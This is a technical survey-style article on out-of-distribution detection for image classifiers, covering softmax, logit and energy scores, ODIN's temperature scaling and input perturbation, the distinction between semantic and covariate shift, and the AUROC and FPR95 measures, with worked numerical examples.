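# Out-of-distribution detection: ODIN, Generalised ODIN and the difficulty of telling unfamiliar inputs from corrupted ones

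## The detection task, the two kinds of shift and the measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the problem of recognising when an input to a deployed machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier trained only on dogs and cats might label a photograph of a fox "dog", and a detector should flag the photograph before anyone acts on that label.

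### How a classifier arrives at a label

The network works in stages. Its layers turn the pixels into successive lists of numbers, and the last list before the output layer holds the penultimate features, written here as $\phi(x)$ for an image $x$. The output layer combines these features with one set of learned weights per class, which gives each class $i$ a raw score called its logit, $f_i(x) = w_i^\top \phi(x) + b_i$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

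$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_j \exp f_j(x)}$$

The label is the class with the largest probability.

If the fox gets a logit of 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", the exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, so softmax gives "dog" a probability of 88%. Logits of −3 and −5 would give the same 88%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities therefore don't show when the evidence for both classes is weak. They must sum to one over the known classes, with no probability assigned to "neither", so the classifier names a known class whatever the picture shows.

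That design rests on a closed-world assumption that inputs in use will come from the training distribution. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generalized ODIN* that when the assumption fails, the failure is often silent, with the program returning a label as usual and reporting no error. The probability attached to the label is not much of a warning either. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average.

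Training does little to correct this, because it rewards only the features that separate dogs from cats. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a dog-and-cat classifier may confidently mislabel even an aeroplane that shares some of those features. Some methods add unfamiliar pictures to the training set, but Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced ODIN, object that possible OOD inputs are endless, so no training set could cover them.

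After the classifier labels an image, a detector decides whether to accept the image as ID or reject it as OOD. It computes a score $s(x)$ and accepts the image if $s(x) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold. The baseline score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which was 88% in the example; other scores use the logits or the penultimate features. A post-hoc detector works on an already trained classifier and does not change the labels of accepted images.

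The score ranks the inputs, and the threshold sets the score below which the detector rejects them. With MSP as the score, the fox passes at a threshold of 0.8 and fails at 0.9, but at 0.9 the detector also rejects every dog and cat to which the classifier gives less than 90%. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other, whereas a better score can rank foxes below dogs.

### Two kinds of shift

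A clear photograph of a fox and a blurred photograph of a dog both differ from a training set of clear dog and cat photographs, the first because of the animal it shows and the second because of the blur.

The fox is a case of semantic shift, since its class is absent from training. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define this shift by labels, requiring that the new data and the training data have no classes in common. An input of this kind is *unfamiliar*. The blurred dog is a case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of images changes, $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x)$, but the right label for a given image stays the same, $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$. Hsu and colleagues call this non-semantic shift and give cartoons and sketches of known objects as examples. A *corrupted* input is a narrower case, a picture of a known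 class degraded by noise, blur, weather or compression.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) draws the two shifts as separate axes. This is helpful because an input can move along both at once, as a pencil sketch of a fox does. The paper's formal definition of semantic shift is less helpful. It requires $P(y \mid x)$ to change while $P(x)$ stays fixed, but adding photographs of a new class, such as foxes, also changes $P(x)$. The condition on labels is easier to apply.

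The line between semantic and covariate shift is still not always clear. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. The network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is an odd-looking member of a known class and its shift is arguably covariate. The same doubt applies to a fox shown to a network trained to separate dogs from cats, since that network may have learned something closer to "canine" against "feline". People settle the matter by convention when they name the classes, and the network has only its training examples from which to learn that convention.

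Researchers also disagree about which shifts make an input OOD. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the mainstream view, that an input is OOD if its label was absent from training, and notes that some work also rejects covariate-shifted inputs because accuracy on them often drops sharply. Hsu and colleagues count both kinds of shift as OOD. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues instead that a detector should accept covariate-shifted pictures of known classes, because a good model should cope with a change of appearance.

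Even a formal definition leaves a choice about which shifts count as out-of-distribution (OOD). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, observe that earlier papers had not formally defined the term, and they supply a definition. Roughly, a distribution over image-label pairs is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the reference distribution has almost none. Read literally, this seems to cover heavily blurred dogs whenever the training distribution contains no such pictures. Yet Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because its label is known, regardless of the image's density under the training distribution.

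### Two goals

Behind the disagreement stand two different purposes. *New-class detection* aims to reject every input from an unknown class and nothing else. It is close kin to open-set recognition, a field with its own literature in which, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe it, a model must label the known classes correctly and pick out images from classes it never saw. *Failure detection* aims to reject every input that the classifier gets wrong, whatever the cause. (Some papers keep that name, or "failure prediction", for mistakes on known classes alone.)

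| Picture | Classifier's label | New-class detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear fox | dog or cat | reject | reject |
| Blurred dog | dog | accept | accept |
| Blurred dog | cat | accept | reject |
| Clear dog | cat | accept | reject |

The goals require the same decision for the fox, because any label the classifier can give it is wrong. They require the same decision for the blurred dog only if the classifier still labels it correctly. The goals also differ in the last row, which involves no distribution shift.

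In new-class detection, whether a detector should reject a picture depends only on the picture, whereas in failure detection it also depends on the classifier. Rejecting a blurred picture of a dog can therefore be correct for one network and a false alarm for a better one. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) credits the researchers Averly and Chao with a criterion of this second kind, which they call model-specific OOD. Researchers disagree about which goal a detector should serve.

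Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs as related problems and offered one score for both. Later work suggests that a single score is a compromise. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection fell short at failure detection. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small network on the same 100 classes, one in the ordinary way and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another. The CutMix copy was better at rejecting handwritten digits, which belonged to none of its classes, but worse at telling its own mistakes from its correct answers.

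They propose checking first whether the input is ID and, if it is, whether the label is right, with a separate score and threshold for each check. The system accepts a label only when both scores pass. A blurred image of a dog labelled "cat" could then pass the first check, as new-class detection requires, and fail the second. Using a specialised OOD score alongside MSP clearly helped when the unfamiliar images differed greatly from the training classes. It helped only marginally when they were similar, which is when a second score would be most useful.

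### The recurring datasets, near and far

A handful of image collections recur throughout this literature.

- CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplane, bird and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same format and the same number of images (50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing) but 100 classes, none of them shared with CIFAR-10.
- ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.
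- ImageNet-C consists of corrupted versions of ImageNet-1K pictures, with 15 types of corruption at 5 levels of severity.

To test a detector, researchers usually train a classifier on one image collection and take unfamiliar images from another. *Near-OOD* images are hard to tell apart from the training classes, and *far-OOD* images are easy to tell apart. For the dog-and-cat classifier, a fox would normally count as near and a page of handwriting as far.

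Zhang and colleagues separate near-OOD from far-OOD data in two ways. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, they go by content. CIFAR-100 is near because it also shows distinct objects (its "pickup truck" is close to CIFAR-10's "truck"), while digits, textures and scenery are far. With the 1,000 varied classes of ImageNet-1K, they found no clear division by content, so they grouped the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Detectors do worse on the near-OOD group in both cases. This is an empirical finding for CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet-1K it partly follows from how the groups were chosen.

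### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore report measures that treat the ID and OOD groups separately.

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of in-distribution (ID) inputs accepted against the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs accepted at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. If the ID inputs are pets and the OOD inputs are foxes, an AUROC of 80% means that the pet scores higher in 80 of 100 random pairs. Chance is 50%, and below that the detector ranks OOD inputs as more familiar than ID inputs. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold,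 though anyone who deploys a detector has to choose one.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A lower value is better.

Papers differ on which group is "positive". Liang and colleagues treat ID as positive, which yields the definition just given. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD as positive, as do Zhang and colleagues. "FPR95" then means the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. Switching the positive group changes FPR95, but AUROC stays the same provided the scores change sign along with the labels.

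The two conventions can give very different FPR95 values for the same detector on the same data. Suppose ID scores follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is about 81% under both conventions. With ID as positive, the threshold is 0.36 and FPR95 is 43%. With OOD as positive, the threshold is 3.29 and the detector flags 90% of the ID inputs, so FPR95 is 90%. FPR95 figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable unless the papers use the same convention. From here on, ID is the positive class, a higher score means a more ID-like input, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted.

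### What the measures leave out

Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, but in use this strongly affects how many of a detector's rejections are correct. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs (an FPR95 of 40%), the detector wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, or 495, and correctly rejects 60 of the 100 OOD inputs. Only 60 of its 555 rejections, about 11%, are correct.

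If half of the 10,000 inputs had been OOD, the same detector at the same threshold would have raised 250 false alarms and 3,000 true ones, so 92% of its alarms would have been correct. AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in both cases. For this reason Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the proportion of OOD inputs. An AUPR figure therefore holds only for the proportion used in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD image for every five ID images, and at that proportion about 71% of the example detector's alarms would be correct. The percentage would be far lower for a system that receives one fox in every hundred pictures.

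Which rejections count as false alarms also depends on the goal. All 495 are false alarms for new-class detection, but some may well be pictures of dogs that the classifier would have labelled "cat", and rejecting those is correct for failure detection.

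## Confidence scores read from the classifier's output

The cheapest detectors use only the logits or probabilities that a classifier computes anyway. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score of this kind, MSP:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i p_i(x)$$

MSP needs no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar inputs. Salehi and colleagues, writing five years after the 2016 paper, credit it with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describe MSP as a baseline that is still not easy to beat.

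### The softmax baseline and its tests

Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that a classifier tends to give its chosen label a higher probability when the label is right than when the label is wrong or the input comes from another distribution. Even if these probabilities are too high in every case, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) can still work as a score, provided it is higher for the right answers.

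They tested this on images, text and speech. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the score separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and from random noise with 97%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the figures were 91% and 88%. The score also detected mistakes on the known classes, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100.

In the speech tests, MSP separated clean recordings almost perfectly (98% to 100%) from recordings mixed with street, train or restaurant noise. A listener could still make out the speakers, so in the terms used here the noisy recordings are corrupted rather than unfamiliar. The first tests of MSP therefore already counted both corrupted and unfamiliar inputs as OOD. Rejecting the noisy recordings made sense for failure detection, since the recogniser's errors more than doubled on them.

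MSP did worse when the new inputs resembled the training data. With a network that sorted newsgroup posts into 15 topics, it scored only 75% at detecting posts on five other topics. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, it scored 80% at detecting tweets but 61% at detecting blog posts, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

### Why noise can get a high probability

The digit classifier gave its predicted class an average probability of 91% on random noise, but only 86% on handwritten digits that it misclassified. MSP still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%, because most digits scored higher than the noise.

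Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high probabilities to the exponential in softmax. Each one-unit increase in the gap between two logits multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. If nine of ten digit classes have equal logits, a lead of 2 gives the tenth class a probability of 45%, a lead of 4.5 gives it 91%, and a lead of 7 gives it 99%. There is no particular reason to expect noise to produce ten equal logits, and a moderate imbalance is enough for a confident answer.

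In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a theorem about inputs far from the training data for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant, $f_i(x) = v_i^\top x + a_i$.

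As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the point $\alpha x$ eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$. The leading class's probability therefore approaches 1 for almost every $x$, provided that no two classes share the same $v_i$ in that region.

Hein and colleagues conclude that methods that work on the classifier's output cannot identify these inputs as OOD. They note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit. The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fall with distance, but it doesn't by itself explain the 91%.

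### Maximum logit and energy

Two later scores skip the softmax step. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit:

$$s_{\max}(x) = \max_i f_i(x)$$

They replaced MSP with the maximum logit because, when there are hundreds of classes, softmax divides the probability among similar ones and a familiar object can score low. On CIFAR-10 the change made almost no difference, with an average AUROC of 90.1% for MSP and 90.2% for the maximum logit. For a network trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, the average rose from 76% to 86%.

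Much of that rise came from artificial images. AUROC rose from 72% to 98% against computer-generated blobs, but only from 61% to 64% against photographs of scene types missing from the training set, a test closer to new-class detection.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used all the logits. They borrowed the idea of energy from physics, where a lower energy goes with a more probable state, and defined the energy of an input as $E(x) = -\log \sum_i \exp f_i(x)$. The detection score is the negative energy, so that a higher score again means a more familiar input:

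$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_i \exp f_i(x)$$

The original formula also contains a temperature, but raising it above 1 made detection worse.

In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 picture a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99. The energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11, a much clearer separation. Across six sets of OOD images, using the energy score instead of the top probability cut the average FPR95, which is measured at a single threshold, from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC, which covers all thresholds, rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets, textures and house numbers.

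The three scores differ in how they treat the classes that came second or lower. Write $m$ for the maximum logit, and let

$$r(x) = \log \sum_i \exp\,(f_i(x) - m)$$

measure the competition from the other classes. It is close to 0 when one class is far ahead and reaches $\log K$ when all $K$ classes tie. Then

$$s_{\max} = m, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = m + r, \qquad \log s_{\text{MSP}} = -r.$$

MSP depends only on the competition, because normalising removes $m$, which the maximum logit and the energy score both keep. For a fixed $m$, stronger competition lowers MSP, raises the energy score and leaves the maximum logit unchanged.

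Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score follows the density of the training data, so that a low score marks an improbable input. The standard training loss, $-\log p_y(x)$ for the correct label $y$, gives only limited support for this. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not directly constrain their overall level, which affects the energy score but not MSP. If familiar images get higher logits, that is a by-product of how the network learned to separate its classes.

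### Two inputs that the scores rank differently

Take a classifier with three classes and two inputs, A with logits (10, 8, 0) and B with logits (3, 0, 0).

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition $r$ | 0.127 | 0.095 |
| MSP | 0.881 | 0.909 |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 3 |
| Energy score | 10.13 | 3.09 |

MSP scores B as more familiar because B's largest logit exceeds its others by slightly more, but the maximum logit and the energy score both rate A as much more familiar.

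Neither order is right in general. Suppose the classes are husky, malamute and teapot. A could be a clear photograph of a husky, which looks much like a malamute, and B could be an unknown object that faintly resembles a husky. The maximum logit and the energy score would then rank them correctly. But A could also be a wolf, with strong features of both breeds, and B a husky so far from the camera that all its features are weak. In that case, MSP would rank them correctly.

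Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, remark that smaller versions of an object often get smaller logits, so a distant husky may well score lower than a close one. They also point out that some studies found longer penultimate feature vectors for unknown images than for known ones, while others found shorter ones. Longer vectors tend to produce larger logits, so a large logit can't be a reliable sign of familiarity for every network.

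The best-performing score varies by network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), MSP worked best on ResNet-50d, the energy score on MobileNetV3 and the maximum logit on Swin Transformer. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) found the energy score about three points of AUROC ahead of MSP on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and up to one point behind it on two transformer networks.

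How well these scores work also depends on the quality of the classifier. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) compared MSP and two specially trained methods on small image collections and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC against unknown ones. They then improved the ordinary classifier with longer training and more varied training images, switched from MSP to the maximum logit, and matched or beat more elaborate methods. Some apparent improvements in scoring may therefore come from better classifiers.

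### Recent scores built from the logits

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed combining the same logits into a score called LogitGap, the average difference between the top logit and each of the others. LogitGap is (2 + 10)/2 = 6 for A and 3 for B, so it ranks A above B, as the maximum logit does. They also recommend using only the highest $N$ logits, because the lowest ones mostly add noise. With $N = 2$, A scores 2 and B scores 3, so the order flips again.

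The LogitGap paper criticises softmax for ignoring the absolute size of the logits, but LogitGap ignores it too, since adding 5 to every logit leaves all the gaps the same. LogitGap does keep the size of a large gap, which softmax squeezes into the narrow range just below 100%. The paper also proves that LogitGap's FPR95 is no worse than that of MSP, but only if the softmax temperature exceeds $2(K-1)$, which is 18 for ten classes and 1,998 for a thousand. The proof therefore doesn't cover ordinary MSP, which uses a temperature of 1.

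In the CIFAR-10 test by Liang, Hou and colleagues, LogitGap had an average FPR95 of 35%, against 37% for MSP and 48% for both the maximum logit and the energy score. Liu and colleagues found the reverse order on CIFAR-10, with another network and a different mix of OOD images. The measure may also explain part of the difference, because Liang, Hou and colleagues define FPR95 with ID as the positive class but follow the OpenOOD protocol, which treats OOD as the positive class. By AUROC, all four scores lie between 89.8% and 90.6%.

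*TriScore* (2026) corrects a different fault in the energy score. Some classes have high logits on average across images, so an input that resembles one of them gets a high energy score for that reason alone. The method subtracts each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy, then combines the result with two other signals. These refinements are useful, but none of them adds information to the logits.

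### What the last layer leaves out

All the scores above are limited by depending only on the logits, because the last layer discards much of the information in the penultimate features. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 penultimate features and 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. Two images whose features differ only in those directions get the same MSP, maximum logit and energy score.

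Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so a feature with a weight near zero hardly affects it. In a classifier of dogs and cats, a feature that responds to a fox's white-tipped tail may have little weight for either class. The fox's muzzle and fur can then produce a "dog" logit as high as a real dog's, and the tail does little to lower it.

Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the effect with one ImageNet class. They compared 40 images of the class with the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average logits were hard to tell apart, at 8.96 and 8.14. When the score also included a comparison of the features with their usual values for the class, the averages were 0.65 and 0.37. Selecting the most confident unknowns deliberately makes this a hard case for logits, but these are also the inputs that a logit threshold would miss.

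Yang, Kim and Bahk tested how useful the neglected part of the features is. They split the feature vector into a component along the predicted class's weights and a remainder at right angles to it. They describe the remainder as what the classifier discards, which slightly overstates the case because part of it still affects the other classes' scores. For each class, they computed the average direction of the remainder on training images, then scored a new image by how closely its remainder matched.

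Averaged over five combinations of network and training set, this score alone had an AUROC of 81.3%, against 80.6% for the energy score, and the two together reached 84.9%. But when a network trained on CIFAR-100 had to reject the closely related images of CIFAR-10, the combination reached 77.4%, below the 79.2% that Yang, Kim and Bahk got from the energy score alone.

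## ODIN: temperature scaling and input perturbation

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", changes the softmax baseline in two ways. It divides the logits by a large temperature before softmax, and it alters the image very slightly to raise the score. Dividing by a temperature only reweights information already in the logits, but altering the image adds information about how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in the pixels, which can differ between two images with identical logits.

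### The algorithm

Liang and colleagues designed ODIN as a post-hoc detector for any trained classifier. It uses softmax with a temperature $T$,

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(f_j(x)/T)},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $T = 1$ gives back ordinary softmax. For each image $x$ the detector goes through six steps.

1. Run $x$ through the network to get the logits, and note the predicted class $\hat y$.
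2. Divide the logits by $T$, apply softmax, and take the probability of the predicted class, $S_{\hat y}(x;T)$.
3. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient $\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)$. For every pixel value, it gives the rate at which the log score would rise if that value increased.
4. Raise each pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ if its gradient is positive and lower it by $\varepsilon$ if its gradient is negative: $\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\big)$.
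5. Run the altered image $\tilde x$ through the network, divide the new logits by the same $T$, and take the largest softmax probability as the ODIN score.
6. Accept the image if the score reaches the threshold $\tau$, and reject it otherwise.

The idea for step 4 came from adversarial attacks, in which a similarly small step lowers the probability of the correct class until the network makes a mistake. ODIN instead raises the probability of the predicted class, so it needs no correct label. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical step size $\varepsilon$ of 0.0014 is about a third of one level on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

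The altered image serves only to compute the score, and the label of an accepted image comes from the first pass.

Ordinary classification takes one forward pass. ODIN adds a backward pass and a second forward pass, which roughly triples the computation, and it needs access to the network's weights. With $\varepsilon = 0$, steps 3 to 5 are unnecessary and only temperature scaling remains, which takes no more computation than MSP. Temperature scaling can also be applied without the logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each class probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one has the same effect.

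### Why a high temperature helps

Temperature never changes the predicted class, because dividing all the logits of an image by the same positive number preserves their order. But it can change which of two images scores higher, and detection depends on how images rank against each other.

To see how, write $\Delta_i = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_i(x)$ for the gap between the top logit and the logit of class $i$. Dividing the numerator and denominator of softmax by the numerator gives

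$$S_{\hat y}(x;T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq \hat y} \exp(-\Delta_i/T)}.$$

When $T$ is much larger than the gaps, every exponent is close to zero, and $\exp(-z)$ is approximately $1 - z + z^2/2$. Substituting this for each exponential gives

$$S_{\hat y}(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K - \dfrac{K-1}{T}\left[\,U_1 - \dfrac{U_2}{2T}\,\right]}, \qquad U_1 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat y} \Delta_i, \qquad U_2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat y} \Delta_i^2.$$

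$U_1$ is the mean gap and $U_2$ the mean squared gap. Only the expression in square brackets varies between images, and the score rises with it. A larger $U_1$ therefore raises the score and a larger $U_2$ lowers it, but the influence of $U_2$ shrinks as $T$ grows.

Inputs A, with logits (10, 8, 0), and B, with logits (3, 0, 0), from the earlier example show the effect. The table adds input C, with logits (10, 4, 4), which has the same mean gap as A.

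| | Gaps | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | Score at $T=1$ | $T=10$ | $T=100$ | $T=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 10 | 6 | 52 | 0.88076 | 0.45733 | 0.34662 | 0.33467 |
| B | 3 and 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.90944 | 0.40296 | 0.34003 | 0.33400 |
| C | 6 and 6 | 6 | 36 | 0.99507 | 0.47673 | 0.34680 | 0.33467 |

At $T = 1$, B scores higher than A. The order reverses at a temperature of about 1.45, and at $T = 1000$ A scores 0.33467 and B scores 0.33400. A threshold between these two values separates A from B just as well as it would if the gap were wide.

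At $T = 1$, A scores much lower than C because A's second class is only 2 below its first. At $T = 1000$, the two scores agree to five decimal places, so A's close second class no longer lowers its score relative to C's.

Liang and colleagues argue that this penalty mainly affects familiar images. In one example, a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog had a "cat" logit close to its "dog" logit, while the logits for vehicles were far lower. A patch of a TinyImageNet photograph also had one large logit, but the others were close together. Training classes often include similar pairs, such as cats and dogs, so the gaps between a familiar image's largest logit and the others tend to be uneven.

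The same pattern appeared across whole datasets. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-10 images had larger mean gaps than the OOD images, which helps detection at any temperature. They also had a higher $U_2$ than OOD images with the same $U_1$. $U_2$ equals $U_1^2$ plus the variance of the gaps, so the gaps of the CIFAR-10 images were more uneven. The $U_2$ term therefore lowers the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, and a high temperature removes most of this effect.

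The gains flatten as the temperature rises because the correction $U_2/(2T)$ shrinks. For input A, it is 2.6 at $T = 10$, 0.26 at $T = 100$ and 0.026 at $T = 1000$, compared with a mean gap of 6. Once the correction is this small, raising the temperature further hardly changes the ranking. Liang and colleagues proved that the detection error without perturbation approaches a constant as $T$ goes to infinity, and in their CIFAR-10 tests the improvement levelled off above about $T = 100$.

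In that limit the ranking depends only on $U_1$, which is the LogitGap score computed over all the logits. ODIN's temperature step, published in 2017, therefore gives nearly the same ranking as LogitGap, which was proposed in 2025. Both ignore the absolute size of the logits.

With only two classes, temperature has no effect on detection, because there is only one gap between logits and the score rises with it at every $T$. The dog-and-cat classifier would rank foxes and pets in the same order at $T = 1$ and $T = 1000$.

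A very high temperature is not always best with more classes either. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, searched for the best combination of $T$ and $\varepsilon$ on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The best temperature was 10 for nine pairs, 1 for four, 100 for one and 1000 for two. They warn that another run could give different values, but the spread is hard to reconcile with a rule that larger is better. A high temperature also removes the effect of a close competitor, which is sometimes a real sign that the input is OOD, as it was when input A stood for a wolf.

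### Temperature in calibration

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) drew attention to another use of temperature scaling, which is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions with a probability of 80% are right. Modern networks are usually overconfident. A temperature somewhat above 1 lowers the probabilities they give their predictions without changing the predicted labels.

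Guo and colleagues chose $T$ by minimising the ordinary training loss on held-out ID images, adjusting nothing else. They measured the result by grouping predictions of similar confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For a 110-layer ResNet, this average difference fell from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.6% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10.

Calibration requires only mild temperatures. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) reports fitted values between about 1.33 and 1.39 for networks trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN usually uses $T = 1000$, which is more than 700 times as high, and the resulting probabilities no longer indicate how likely a prediction is to be correct. With ten classes, if the predicted class's logit is 10 higher than each of the others, that class gets a probability of 10.09%. This is barely above the 10%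 of a blind guess, although the CIFAR-10 networks in that paper are right about 95% of the time.

Calibration and ODIN also need different data. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the calibration loss has a single best temperature as long as the network makes at least one mistake on the held-out images, so labelled familiar images are enough to choose $T$ for calibration. The temperature that best separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones also depends on the unfamiliar images, so familiar images alone cannot determine it.

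Benchmarks don't always distinguish between temperature scaling for calibration and for OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues list calibrated temperature scaling and ODIN as separate detectors, but they describe ODIN as the same scaling with input perturbation added, without mentioning the difference in $T$. For its temperature-scaling detector on ImageNet, *OpenOOD* (2022) chose $T$ by ODIN's criterion rather than calibration's, picking whichever of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1000 gave the best AUROC against a validation set of OOD images.

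### Why the perturbation helps

A small change $\delta$ to the image changes the log score by about $\sum_k g_k \delta_k$, where $g_k$ is the gradient for pixel value $k$. ODIN sets $\delta_k$ to $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $g_k$, so every term in the sum becomes $\varepsilon |g_k|$ and none is negative. The result is

$$\log S_{\hat y}(\tilde x;T) \approx \log S_{\hat y}(x;T) + \varepsilon\, \big\lVert \nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T) \big\rVert_1,$$

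where the 1-norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. To a first approximation, no other change of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel value would raise the score more.

Since the step raises the score of almost any image, it improves detection only if familiar images gain more. Liang and colleagues found that they usually do. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradient norms than most of the OOD images. This also held between images with the same softmax score, which temperature scaling alone can't separate. The paper shows the difference in plots but gives no average or ratio. The difference was observed in trained networks, and the expansion doesn't explain it.

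At a high temperature the formula becomes simpler. The log score is then roughly a constant plus a multiple of $U_1$, so ODIN ranks images approximately by

$$U_1(x) + \varepsilon\, \lVert \nabla_x U_1(x) \rVert_1.$$

Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image both have a mean gap of 6, but the gradient norm of $U_1$ is 1,000 for the familiar image and 400 for the unfamiliar one. With $\varepsilon = 0.0014$, their scores on this scale become 7.4 and 6.56, so a threshold can separate them.

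The high temperature also helps the perturbation to work. The gradient of the log score is

$$\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i \neq \hat y} S_i(x;T)\, \nabla_x \Delta_i,$$

so each gap counts in proportion to the probability of the competing class. At $T = 1$, a confidently classified image gives its competitors almost no probability. Its gradient nearly vanishes, and the step can raise its score very little. At $T = 1000$, every class has a probability of about $1/K$, and confidence no longer suppresses the gradient.

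Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, saw this suppression in the gradient of the predicted class's log probability with respect to the network's weights instead of the pixels. At $T = 1$, familiar images had smaller gradient norms than unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what ODIN relies on.

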